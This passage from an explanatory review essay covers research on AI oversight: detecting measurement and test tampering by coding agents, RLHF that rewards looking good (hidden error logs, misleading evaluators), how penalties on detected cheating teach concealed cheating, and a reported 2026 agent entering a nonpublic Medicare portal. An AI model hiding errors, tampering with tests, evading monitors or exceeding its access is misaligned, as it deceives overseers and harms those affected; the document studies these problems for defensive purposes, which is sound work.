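The other two datasets have no clear cases of failed tampering. A wrong function often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, so mixed results are poor evidence of it. The models also had trouble predicting these measurements. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their techniques failed for reasons that would also apply in practice or because the datasets were unrealistic.

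Even the diamond result needs some caution. When the researchers replaced Python keywords and common words with random letters, the scores hardly changed, so the models may have relied more on patterns in the generated programs than on understanding the code. The test also left out programs in which the diamond was safe but someone had tampered with a measurement. These made up half of the generated data, and they are cases where a tampering detector and a diamond detector should give different results. However, the techniques worked about as well on programs built from templates kept out of training, so their success did not come only from memorizing particular tricks.

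### Reruns and harder tests

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) returned to the diamonds and the stories in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Stuart Armstrong had earlier looked for a penalty based on undetectability. Their method, ACE, trains two classifiers to fit the trusted labels while encouraging them to disagree on a small share of the untrusted examples, chosen from those where they already disagree most. One classifier may learn "the measurements look good" and the other "the diamond is there". Since a fake always has good measurements and a bad outcome, the researchers keep the classifier that outputs "no" when the two differ.

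ACE does not use any measurements from the untrusted set, so it might work against an AI whose tampering never visibly fails. On the diamonds, its score came within 0.01 of the score from probing for evidence of tampering, and on the stories it did much better than the baselines. But the classifiers can disagree about something irrelevant, and someone has to estimate how often they should disagree.

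Probing for evidence of tampering still scored highest, with 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. Daniels and colleagues give the original scores as 0.95 and 0.86, but suspect that small differences in how the underlying model was trained caused the rise, and warn against comparing the two sets of numbers. The rise may show how much the method depends on the model it starts from, and should not be treated as two years of progress.

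Experiments on "quirky" models suggest the same. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, the researchers trained models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". A simple detector distinguished the two kinds of answer without labels, with an average score of 0.95. That experiment used Mistral 7B. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reported much worse results with Llama 3.1 8B on tasks other than arithmetic. Llama's internal states for Alice and Bob were closer together. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

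Fabien Roger later helped test whether earlier datasets had made this kind of problem look too easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods that learn without labels or from labels on easier tasks. They built datasets in which something else was more noticeable to the model than the truth. In one, the methods had to sort political statements by whether they were true, but most sorted them by political leaning instead. In another, 99% or even 100% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, as might happen when real attacks are rare.

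No method tested was reliable on any of the challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. What people believe may be one of the more noticeable features, in which case a method could produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator.

Other researchers have tried to separate truth from apparent success directly. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses one probe for whether a model judges a solution correct and another for whether it expects the solution to pass the test that determines its reward. The solutions stay the same throughout training, so the probes track changes in the model's assessment rather than in what it writes. If the two signals can be separated reliably, overseers could look for solutions that a model considers wrong but expects to pass.

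### Tampering by coding agents

In newer experiments, models carry out the tampering themselves. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained versions of three models on data with different proportions of cheating examples. They trained a monitor only on the versions whose data contained no cheating or nothing but cheating, then tested it on the versions in between. They labeled each answer by which version wrote it, so the monitor could learn to recognize a model trained to cheat without learning to recognize cheating itself.

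In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 runs in which the model Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems, sometimes with permission to edit the tests. Their prompts encouraged it to pass the tests by any means. Another model, GPT-5.4, examined the files and test results and labelled the shortcuts in individual runs. With a neutral prompt and tests it could not edit, Qwen3-8B took a shortcut in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs.

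A model that deletes a failing test has tried to cheat, but the attempt is unsuccessful if another test still fails. Jiang and colleagues compared detectors trained to recognize every attempt with detectors trained to recognize only successful cheating. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained on every attempt scored between 0.96 and 0.998 at ranking attempts above honest work. Detectors trained only on successes scored between 0.13 and 0.65, and most did worse than guessing. The gap was much smaller when the model could not edit the tests.

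Failed attempts at tampering are therefore useful in both lines of work. Roger and colleagues used them to find successful fakes, while Jiang and colleagues found that a detector may learn to overlook failed attempts if they are labeled innocent. An overseer who marks tampering only when it changes the final verdict is likely to mislabel them this way.

The best detector that reused the model's existing internal states combined them with simple features of the finished files and scored 0.997. This score is not comparable with the 2023 scores, because the detector had thousands of labelled shortcuts to learn from. Much of the evidence was also visible in the finished files, since their features alone were enough to score 0.985. But the internal states were available before the model finished writing, and a detector that used only those states scored 0.949 three-quarters of the way through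 the model's last answer.

The detectors did worse on unfamiliar methods, scoring only 0.76 to 0.82 on test tampering when the researchers left it out of the training examples. They would probably score closer to those figures than to 0.997 on a kind of tampering that nobody has thought of.

### What a perfect detector would miss

The benchmark fairly tests part of the problem, which is whether a technique can recover a fact that the designers withheld. But people or GPT-4 wrote the tampering into the data, so no AI in the 2023 experiments was trying to evade the detector. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, also worries that any benchmark with known answers may represent real cases poorly, and that researchers may be unable to tell whether it does. He suggests using many different benchmarks and deliberately attacking the detectors.

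In an invented example, overseers want a clean floor and check it with a camera and a swab. Mechanistic anomaly detection would probably miss solvent poured where no sensor could detect it, and the benchmark shares this limit.

| What the robot does | Camera and swab | Floor clean? | Benchmark's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mops and stores the used solvent safely | Good | Yes | Real positive |
| Freezes the camera image and switches the swab | Good | No | Fake positive |
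| Mops and pours the used solvent into the soil | Good | Yes | Real positive |

A detector with a perfect score of 1 would flag the second robot and pass the third, because the solvent is not part of the outcome the measurements are about.

The detector can help with the well only if the overseers include clean water in the outcome and test for it. A robot that falsified the test would then produce a fake positive.

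Tampering detection thus improves a perception-relative definition, but the definition still depends on what overseers can perceive. A side effect would count if overseers could perceive it with untampered sensors. An AI could no longer make a harm permissible by tampering with a sensor to hide it, but it could still do harm where there was no sensor.

Roger and colleagues expect the method to work for concrete outcomes that people can measure soon after an action, perhaps within a week, and they acknowledge that some things are hard or expensive to measure. In their example, an AI running a power plant might buy electricity and resell it, or hack the meters, instead of generating any. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum post about *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* objected that the AI could interfere with things outside the plant, where nobody is measuring.

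The reply was that a power-plant AI can probably affect only a small part of the world at first, so its early actions should have effects that overseers can measure. That is a reasonable hope if the AI would need many steps to gain control of anything beyond the plant, but it is less reassuring about pollution, which requires no such control. The plant's cooling water may flow into a river from the first day, and if the damage to the fish takes a year to appear, a week of accurate electricity measurements will not reveal it.

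## From 2024: what partial observation does to learning from human feedback

Developers usually teach language models what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the AI learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. An AI trained this way learns which side effects are acceptable from people who can compare only what they perceive. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp.

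### What the training maximizes

Let s stand for everything that happens during a job, and let G(s) be its return, the total value an evaluator would give it if they knew all of it. The usual theory assumes that the evaluator sees two jobs in full and prefers the first with probability

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β · (G(s) − G(s′))).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better job. With enough comparisons, developers can infer the differences in return from the evaluator's choices. They then know G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect what the AI should do.

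Lang and colleagues changed one assumption. In their model the AI still sees the full state, but the evaluator sees only the observations O(s), such as a log file. From these the evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that s′ is what really happened. They then judge the job by its expected return,

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened. Standard training treats the evaluator's choices as if they had seen everything. It works backwards in the same way as before, but now arrives at G_obs instead of G. The AI therefore learns to maximize how good its work looks to the evaluator.

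Everitt and colleagues' household robot had a broken reward sensor, but here nothing is broken and the evaluator answers honestly. The model also assumes evaluators are more consistent than they really are. The gap between G_obs and G disappears, on average, if the evaluator knows exactly how the AI chooses its actions and can work out the consequences perfectly, but an evaluator who knew that much about a cleaning robot would already know where it pours its solvent.

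### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can overestimate a job or underestimate it:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything an AI does, and compare an AI that maximizes how good its work looks to the evaluator with one that does what is actually best. The first AI shows deceptive inflation if the evaluator overestimates its work more than the second AI's and the work also looks better. It shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates its work less than the second AI's but the work is actually worse.

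Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If the best-looking policy looks better than the truly best policy but performs worse, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

For any policy, the average apparent return minus the average real return equals the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. This difference is larger for the best-looking policy than for the best policy, because the best-looking policy has a higher apparent return and a lower real return. It must therefore have a higher average E⁺, a lower average E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower real return is overjustification.

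"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator and does not require the AI to intend anything. The theorem also sets no minimum for the damage, which could be trivial.

### An installation with hidden errors

Lang and colleagues assign points to the outcomes in their example of an assistant that redirects error messages. The agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It earns another 10 points if that installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails, or 6 if it has hidden the error message.

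When a log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failed CUDA installation. In the first case below, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that such a log hides a failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | Real return, case 1 | Apparent return, case 1 | Real return, case 2 | Apparent return, case 2 |
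|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In case 1, hiding errors looks best to the evaluator. Half the time, CUDA installs and the evaluator sees a job worth 11. The other half, the log shows only the drivers, and the evaluator values the job at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The evaluator's average is 4.5, but the true average is 3, so this is deceptive inflation.

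In case 2 the agent should stop, since CUDA will almost certainly fail. But stopping looks very bad to such a suspicious evaluator, so the agent learns to attempt the installation and log the error. It loses 3.5 points of real value to show that it has nothing to hide, which is overjustification.

Suspicion alone does not solve the problem. In case 1, the agent stops hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion passes 5/6. But if CUDA's chance of installing is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion makes standard training produce an agent that stops without attempting the installation. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while an attempt with hidden errors produces either the same log or a visible success, so the attempt always looks better to the evaluator.

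### The cost of visible proof

In another of their examples, an agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for it. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message by default. The agent can turn on detailed logging, but the evaluator dislikes reading long logs. If the evaluator tends to assume that no message means success, the agent learns to skip NumPy and let the evaluator believe it is installed. The agent learns to produce the long log if the evaluator instead tends to assume that NumPy was skipped.

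Lang and colleagues compare this with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning, but instead fills the hour with evidence of work already done. The adviser ends up better informed, but the project suffers.

Overseers who judge side effects by appearances can therefore penalize behaviour that is harmless but that they cannot confirm is harmless, as well as allow harm that they do not see. Suppose overseers become suspicious whenever a bottle of used solvent disappears from view. A cleaning robot that locks the solvent safely in a cupboard will get poor ratings. It may learn to leave the solvent in an open tray under the camera instead, where overseers can see that none has been poured away, but the fumes fill the office.

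### Human evaluators with too little time

The theory assumes a simplified evaluator, but there is also evidence from real ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF and asked people to judge the models' work from before and after the training. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

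For the question task, the researchers tried two rewards, one modelled on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, although a correct program had to pass all the tests, an average of 34 per problem.

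| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. With the first reward, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it failed.

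After training, the question-answering model made up or selected evidence for wrong answers and gave arguments with subtle flaws. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. Nobody had instructed either model to mislead people. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that was almost perfect (a score of 0.993) at detecting flaws in a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than guessing on these models.

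This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce something like deceptive inflation, but the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The models were small, the time limits were tight, and the programming reward copied the evaluators' habit of running only easy tests. The evaluators had access to the whole passage or program but lacked the time to examine it. Having that access makes little difference to an AI trained on their ratings, because an error that takes an hour to find affects a three-minute rating in much the same way as a hidden one.

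### What a model of the evaluator can recover

Part of the problem comes from treating the evaluator as if they saw everything. If developers knew the evaluator's beliefs, B, they could ask which returns would lead someone with those beliefs to make the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues worked out when this method recovers the true return.

In the NumPy example it does. Suppose Python is worth 1 point and a failed NumPy installation costs 1. An evaluator who sees a log with only Python in it thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy is installed too, and values the log at 5.5 points. From other logs, which have only one possible explanation, developers can work out that stopping after Python is worth 1. Since

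0.9 · x + 0.1 · 1 = 5.5,

a silent success must be worth x = 6. The evaluator has never been certain of seeing a silent success, but the feedback still determines its value.

This does not work in the CUDA example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback depends only on their average value. Success might be worth 10 points in both cases, or −90 with normal logging and 110 with errors hidden. Both sets of values average 10, so they lead the evaluator to make the same choices, but an AI that settled on the second would hide its errors whenever it could.

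In general, the feedback cannot rule out adding some G′ to the true return if

Σ B(s | o) · G′(s) = 0

for every observation o, provided that rewards for individual states could add up to G′. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the return up to a constant. Otherwise, part of the return remains unknown however much feedback the developers collect.

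In an invented example about side effects, overseers see a clean floor and notice that a bottle of solvent is gone. They always believe there is a 90% chance that the robot stored the solvent and a 10% chance that the robot poured it into the ground.

| Possible values | Solvent stored | Solvent poured away | Value of what overseers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring is terrible | 10 | −90 | 0 |
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
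| Pouring is excellent | −10 | 90 | 0 |

If the overseers never observe anything that distinguishes storing from pouring, their ratings will be the same in all three rows. This is a formal limit on learning a state-based objective from observers. People may care a great deal about the groundwater, but an AI cannot learn that from their ratings of clean floors, even if it knows exactly what they believe when rating. It would need other evidence, such as a soil inspection or a plain statement that polluting groundwater is wrong.

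Lang and colleagues tested the correction in small simulations. In three of four cases where standard training chose badly, taking the evaluator's beliefs into account produced the best policy. The exception was case 1 of the CUDA example, where the agent kept hiding errors. They attributed the success in case 2 to luck, because the feedback had left the return ambiguous there too. They also constructed an example in which some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than maximizing appearances, so correcting for beliefs is not automatically safer.

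Nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs exactly. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But this guarantee weakens when the observations barely distinguish two outcomes, which is when overseers need it most.

### Learning from one recognized case

People do not form beliefs about every detail of what a robot or a program has done. Lang and Forré assume instead that they think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. The true return adds up the features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it:

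G(s) = Σ (strength of feature in s) · (value of feature).

The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but it uses the strength they believe each feature has. Developers can solve for the values if they know these beliefs and the beliefs vary enough. The beliefs vary enough if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has believed they were seeing.

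In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Since the evaluator never believes they are looking at a vulnerability, the ratings don't reflect how good or bad vulnerabilities are, and a system that learns from them could rate vulnerabilities as good.

The problem disappears when the researchers add a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. Suppose the evaluator rates this code −6, rates the code with the missed vulnerability 2, and believes the two are otherwise alike. The system can then infer that a vulnerability lowers the rating by 8, so the code rated 2 should also get −6.

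This is the most encouraging result for overseers who want a state-based penalty. Recognizing and rating a single solvent spill could be enough for an AI to learn from them how bad spills are, including those nobody sees.

However, the system must already be able to tell which jobs contain a spill and know which spills the overseers missed. Its list of features must also include "a spill" rather than "a spill that the overseers notice". Demski's bridge classifier had the same problem. Lang and Forré's mathematics shows what follows once someone has chosen the right features, but not how to choose them.

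They suggest that developers could rely less on an exact list by using a larger model of the evaluator, as long as weighted sums of its features can reproduce the evaluator's real features and beliefs. If the larger model leaves no ambiguity, it gives the correct return. But because it can represent more possible values, it may leave more ambiguity than the true model would.

Knowledge about people's values can help remove this ambiguity. In one example, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and has to press a button, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. The evaluator's ratings leave the return ambiguous if the system considers every reward for pressing, but determine it completely if the system assumes that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is. For practical use, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal representations of large AI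 models, but they leave testing this to future work.

### When an assistant shares the human's goal

Another approach is the assistance game, in which a person and an AI receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on, so the AI has to learn this by watching and helping. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied games in which neither player sees the whole state.

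One of the paper's examples reverses the result about hidden error messages. An assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and has a 50% chance of success. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 points on average, so the person does better not to run it. If the assistant turns logging back on, the person can run the experiment only when CUDA works, and earns 0.5 points on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

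Emmons and colleagues found three cases in which an assistant with the right goal still hides something. In one, the assistant has no other way to communicate what it knows. If a person is choosing from ten versions of CUDA and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software, it can help by removing the incompatible ones from the list. A person who understands what the assistant is doing learns more from the shorter list than from the full one.

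An assistant may also hide facts to learn what a person wants. When someone chooses between two computers with ordinary processors, the assistant can't learn whether they would prefer one built for graphics. It can find out by making one of the computers look like a graphics machine and seeing which the person chooses. This deceives the person, though it may help the assistant make better choices for them later.

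The remaining exception comes from human error. Suppose a person chooses between two settings, one of which is worthless while the other is worth either 1 or 7 points with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting but not its value, so the person expects it to be worth 4. A full manual gives the exact value. If the person chooses according to the formula for σ above, with β equal to 1, they pick the better setting 98% of the time with the summary. With the manual, they pick it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73% when it is worth 1. On average, they get about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

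These examples count against treating every loss of information as a harmful side effect, but they are a weaker case for letting AI systems hide things. Emmons and colleagues prove that neither of the first two reasons makes hiding necessary if the two players can send each other messages freely. An assistant that can edit a list of packages can usually also write "version 12 won't work here". They note that people need time to read messages and may misunderstand them. Still, the assistant in these games has the person's real interests as its reward, and an overseer who finds that an AI has hidden something can't be sure the same is true of that AI.

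### When only the AI can inspect the situation

An AI may know that an action is dangerous when its overseer cannot check. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models this with a warehouse robot that is planning to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator on the floor cannot see this. The robot does not know how much the operator cares about safety compared with speed.

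If the bracket is sound, the grasp is worth 430 points on average to a safety-conscious operator. If it is damaged, the stack will probably fall and the average is −840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so for her the grasp is worth

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

The robot can either act without asking or lose 100 points to ask first. The operator can stop it only if it asks. But if she believes a request carries no information about the shelf, she will rely on her estimate of 49 and let the robot continue. The robot expects this, so it does not ask, and the stack falls.

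If the robot and its operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, the operator infers from a request that the bracket is damaged and stops the grasp. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its operator is safety-conscious, so this understanding gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points compared with never asking.

Tong calculates that asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator is safety-conscious is above 100/840, or about 12%. Without the agreement, such an operator intervenes only if she puts the chance of damage above 430/1,270, or about 34%. When the first chance is above its threshold and the second is below its own, the lack of an agreement leads to avoidable harm, because the robot knows about the danger and the operator would want to stop it, but neither acts. An overseer can make such cases less common without seeing more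 of the shelf, by keeping requests rare enough to be informative.

Repetition can also help. When the bracket is damaged, each grasp has a 90% chance of dropping the item or toppling the stack. Neither can happen on a sound shelf, so the operator soon discovers the problem. Or the robot can keep asking whenever there is a danger. In Tong's version, the operator ignores the first request because she has already made her decision, so one dangerous grasp still goes ahead, but she takes the request into account from the next round on.

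An operator can learn from accidents only if she can see them. Tong estimates that the time this learning takes is inversely proportional to how much each outcome reveals about the danger. If solvent poured into the soil looks the same to her as solvent stored safely, the outcomes reveal nothing and she never learns about the danger.

The game is also limited in handling hidden side effects, because the operator's rewards depend on the outcomes she observes. A leak that never appeared in her records would not lower the score, so the robot would have no reason to ask about it.

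Defining the rewards over the state would give the robot a reason to ask before pouring the solvent, even if the operator could never test the groundwater. But the agreement also depends on the robot and the operator having the same reward. A robot trained by RLHF on what the operator sees would have a different reward, and might earn more of it by pouring the solvent without asking.

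## From 2025: penalties on detected misconduct, and side effects noticed late

If an operator can't tell whether a robot stored solvent in a cupboard or poured it into the soil, she can't penalize the robot for pouring it away. People who want to define side effects by what overseers can perceive can therefore make the practical argument that a rule is of little use if nobody can tell when an AI has broken it.

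### The argument from enforcement

Suppose a city bans cleaning companies from polluting groundwater, but its inspectors can examine only floors. One company pays for proper disposal, while another lets its robots pour solvent on the ground. Both pass every inspection, but the company that obeyed the rule has higher costs. If inspectors punish on suspicion instead, they will also penalize robots that stored the solvent safely. A rule limited to what inspectors can perceive avoids both problems. Companies know what will count against them, and inspectors who disagree can look at the same evidence.

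This is a good argument about penalties but a weaker one about what to forbid, because overseers can require a safe procedure, as the EPA does, instead of relying on catching each breach. They can also act on a breach that somebody discovers years later, but only if it already counted as a breach when nobody knew about it.

Penalizing detected misconduct has another drawback when overseers use it to train an AI, because the AI can learn to commit the same misconduct less visibly.

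### A penalty on detected cheating

In *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg works out when this happens. His model has an agent that receives a series of tasks, some of which have no legitimate solution. On each task, the agent can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that it cannot solve the task. A completed task earns 1 point. Cheating subtracts k points, and concealing it subtracts a further c. A monitor detects overt cheating with probability d₁ and concealed cheating with a lower probability d₂.

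At first detection has no consequences. The developer then withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, so the average payoffs become

overt cheating = 1 − d₁ − k

concealed cheating = 1 − d₂ − k − c.

Concealed cheating pays more than overt cheating if

d₁ − d₂ > c,

which means that concealment lowers the chance of detection by more than it costs.

In this model, cheating is "concealed" if the monitor catches it less often, whether or not the agent intends to hide it. For example, a cleaning robot might need to dispose of used solvent when the waste depot is closed. It could pour the solvent down the sink in front of a camera, or carry it outside and pour it behind the building. The walk counts as the effort of concealment, even if the robot doesn't know that the camera matters.

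Suppose the monitor detects overt cheating 90% of the time and concealed cheating 30% of the time, concealment costs 0.1, and cheating costs 0.05. On a task with no legitimate solution, the payoffs are:

| What the agent does | Before the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats overtly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheats in a concealed way | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Gives up | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes overt cheating almost worthless, but the agent's best option is then to conceal its cheating. Giving up would be best only if the monitor caught more than 95% of overt cheating and more than 85% of concealed cheating.

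The penalty works better on tasks that the agent can solve. If honest work reduces the reward by 0.2, it yields 0.8, which is less than overt cheating yielded before the penalty but more than either kind of cheating yields afterwards. If the agent thinks a task is impossible with probability w, honest work yields 0.8 × (1 − w) on average. Concealed cheating yields 0.55 whether or not the task is possible, so the agent cheats once w passes about 31%, including on some tasks that have honest solutions.

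Overseers may think the penalty has worked because, as in deceptive inflation, the agent's conduct looks better than it is. In Hochberg's example, 30% of tasks are impossible, and the monitor catches 90% of overt cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating. After the penalty, the share of tasks flagged falls from 29% to 3%, but the agent ends up cheating on nearly every impossible task.

Hochberg suggests checking for this with a second monitor that the developer never uses in training. If it catches 60% of concealed cheating, it will still flag 18% of tasks, and the gap between 18% and 3% indicates that the cheating has continued. This comparison requires that the two monitors detect overt cheating equally well, that they raise false alarms equally often, and that the second doesn't share the first one's blind spots.

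### Larger fines

Overseers could try to make up for a low chance of detection with a fine on top of the lost reward. Let F be the fine and f the probability that the monitor flags an agent that has not cheated. Concealed cheating then becomes worse than giving up if

F · (d₂ − f) > 1 − d₂ − k − c.

In the case above, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the fine has to exceed 0.55/0.25 = 2.2 points, which may be acceptable. If the monitor catches only 6% of concealed cheating, the fine has to exceed 79 points. An honest agent would then lose about 4 points per task to false alarms, on average, on tasks worth 0.8 points to it. A cleaning company facing such fines would probably switch off its robots, including the careful ones.

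If the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest work, no fine is large enough to deter the cheating. For example, a penalty that depends on sensors will not stop the robot from pouring away solvent that no sensor can detect. This is about as close as the enforcement argument comes to a proof.

A fine that is too small can also make matters worse by increasing the advantage of concealed cheating over overt cheating. With a fine of 1 point, overt cheating scores −0.85 and concealed cheating still scores 0.25, so the agent has much more reason to move from the sink to the soil than it had without the fine.

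### Removing the reward and paying for honest reports

The result applies only to penalties that depend on detection. Overseers can instead ensure that cheating earns no reward, whether or not anyone detects it. Overt cheating then yields −0.05 and concealed cheating −0.15, so giving up is better than either and hiding brings no advantage. Hochberg's example is a coding agent that earns its reward by rewriting the tests. The developer can stop it from changing the test files and score its programs on tests it never sees. For the cleaning robot, the company might reward solvent returned to the depot as well as a clean floor.

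But someone has to know about the solvent before they can change the robot's reward. Hochberg points out that developers fix the flaws their monitors reveal, so these fixes may also leave the agent with the kinds of cheating that monitors cannot detect.

Another option is to keep the penalty but also reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. In the worked case, a correct report has to earn more than 0.55 to beat concealed cheating. If it earns 0.7 and nobody checks the reports, the agent will report any task it thinks has more than a 12.5% chance of being impossible, including many it could have done. Overseers can discourage this by checking some reports and giving no reward for false ones.

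Checking too many causes a different problem:

| Share of reports checked | Agent works honestly if w is | Agent cheats in a concealed way if w is | Agent reports if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 12.5% | Never | Above 12.5% |
| About 31% | Below 31% | Never | Above 31% |
| All | Below 31% | Between 31% and 79% | Above 79% |

When overseers check everything, an agent that is only fairly sure a task is impossible risks earning nothing for an honest mistake, so it goes back to concealed cheating. The best share to check depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which overseers cannot learn from the monitor's alerts.

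According to Hochberg, OpenAI is adopting something similar. Its expanded graders reward an AI for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company also leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an AI's behaviour during training, because it worries that penalties would teach the AI to hide from the monitors.

Rewarding reports seems promising for side effects that an AI knows about. A robot rewarded for saying "the depot was closed, so the solvent is still here" would have less reason to pour the solvent down the drain. The reward would not help if the robot believed the drain was safe.

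### How well the model fits real training

Hochberg chose the costs and probabilities for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a language model. Hochberg's model also covers only one agent and assumes the agent cannot change how good the monitors are.

In the basic equations, the behaviour with the highest reward always becomes dominant eventually. Hochberg also simulated a small neural network that used the same weights for every task, in which that did not always happen. Concealed cheating that was very rare at first sometimes failed to spread before training ended. Rewards for honest reports failed in 50 of 100 runs, apparently because training on the solvable tasks, where a report is false, made the network less likely to report. When the rewards were in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports.

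Penalizing detected misconduct has had mixed results in experiments on language models. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a model penalized for detected cheating kept cheating but hid its intent. In other work that Hochberg reviews, models trained against an inaccurate lie detector deceived in over 85% of their responses, while models trained against a more accurate one answered honestly. In an Anthropic experiment, penalizing blatant cheating during training stopped it altogether. So penalties can work when the monitor is good or the misconduct is obvious, as the equations predict, but hidden side effects meet neither condition.

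Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which models wrote code and lost reward if a probe of their internal activity detected deception. The models could see one test but not the others. In 72% of comparable runs without a penalty, the pass rate on the visible test exceeded the pass rate on all the tests by more than 30 percentage points. The share of runs with a gap this large fell to 53%, 34% and 14% as the penalty increased. This counts against the idea that heavier penalties usually produce more concealment.

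The probe's score was still poor evidence that a particular model was behaving well. Of the 119 runs with low deception scores, 75 had a gap of more than 10 points, yet a developer who looked only at the score would have accepted all 119. A gap does not prove deliberate cheating, since a program may fail a hidden test by mistake.

### Three incidents in 2026

Researchers usually learn what happened in experiments like these soon after the run ends. Outside the laboratory, finding out can take much longer, as three incidents in the summer of 2026 showed.

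On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered the nonpublic part of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed public and nonpublic files, and the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page adds that it wrote files to an internal server. The government learned about this from OpenAI only in September. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay, and emails and texts reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays within the government too.

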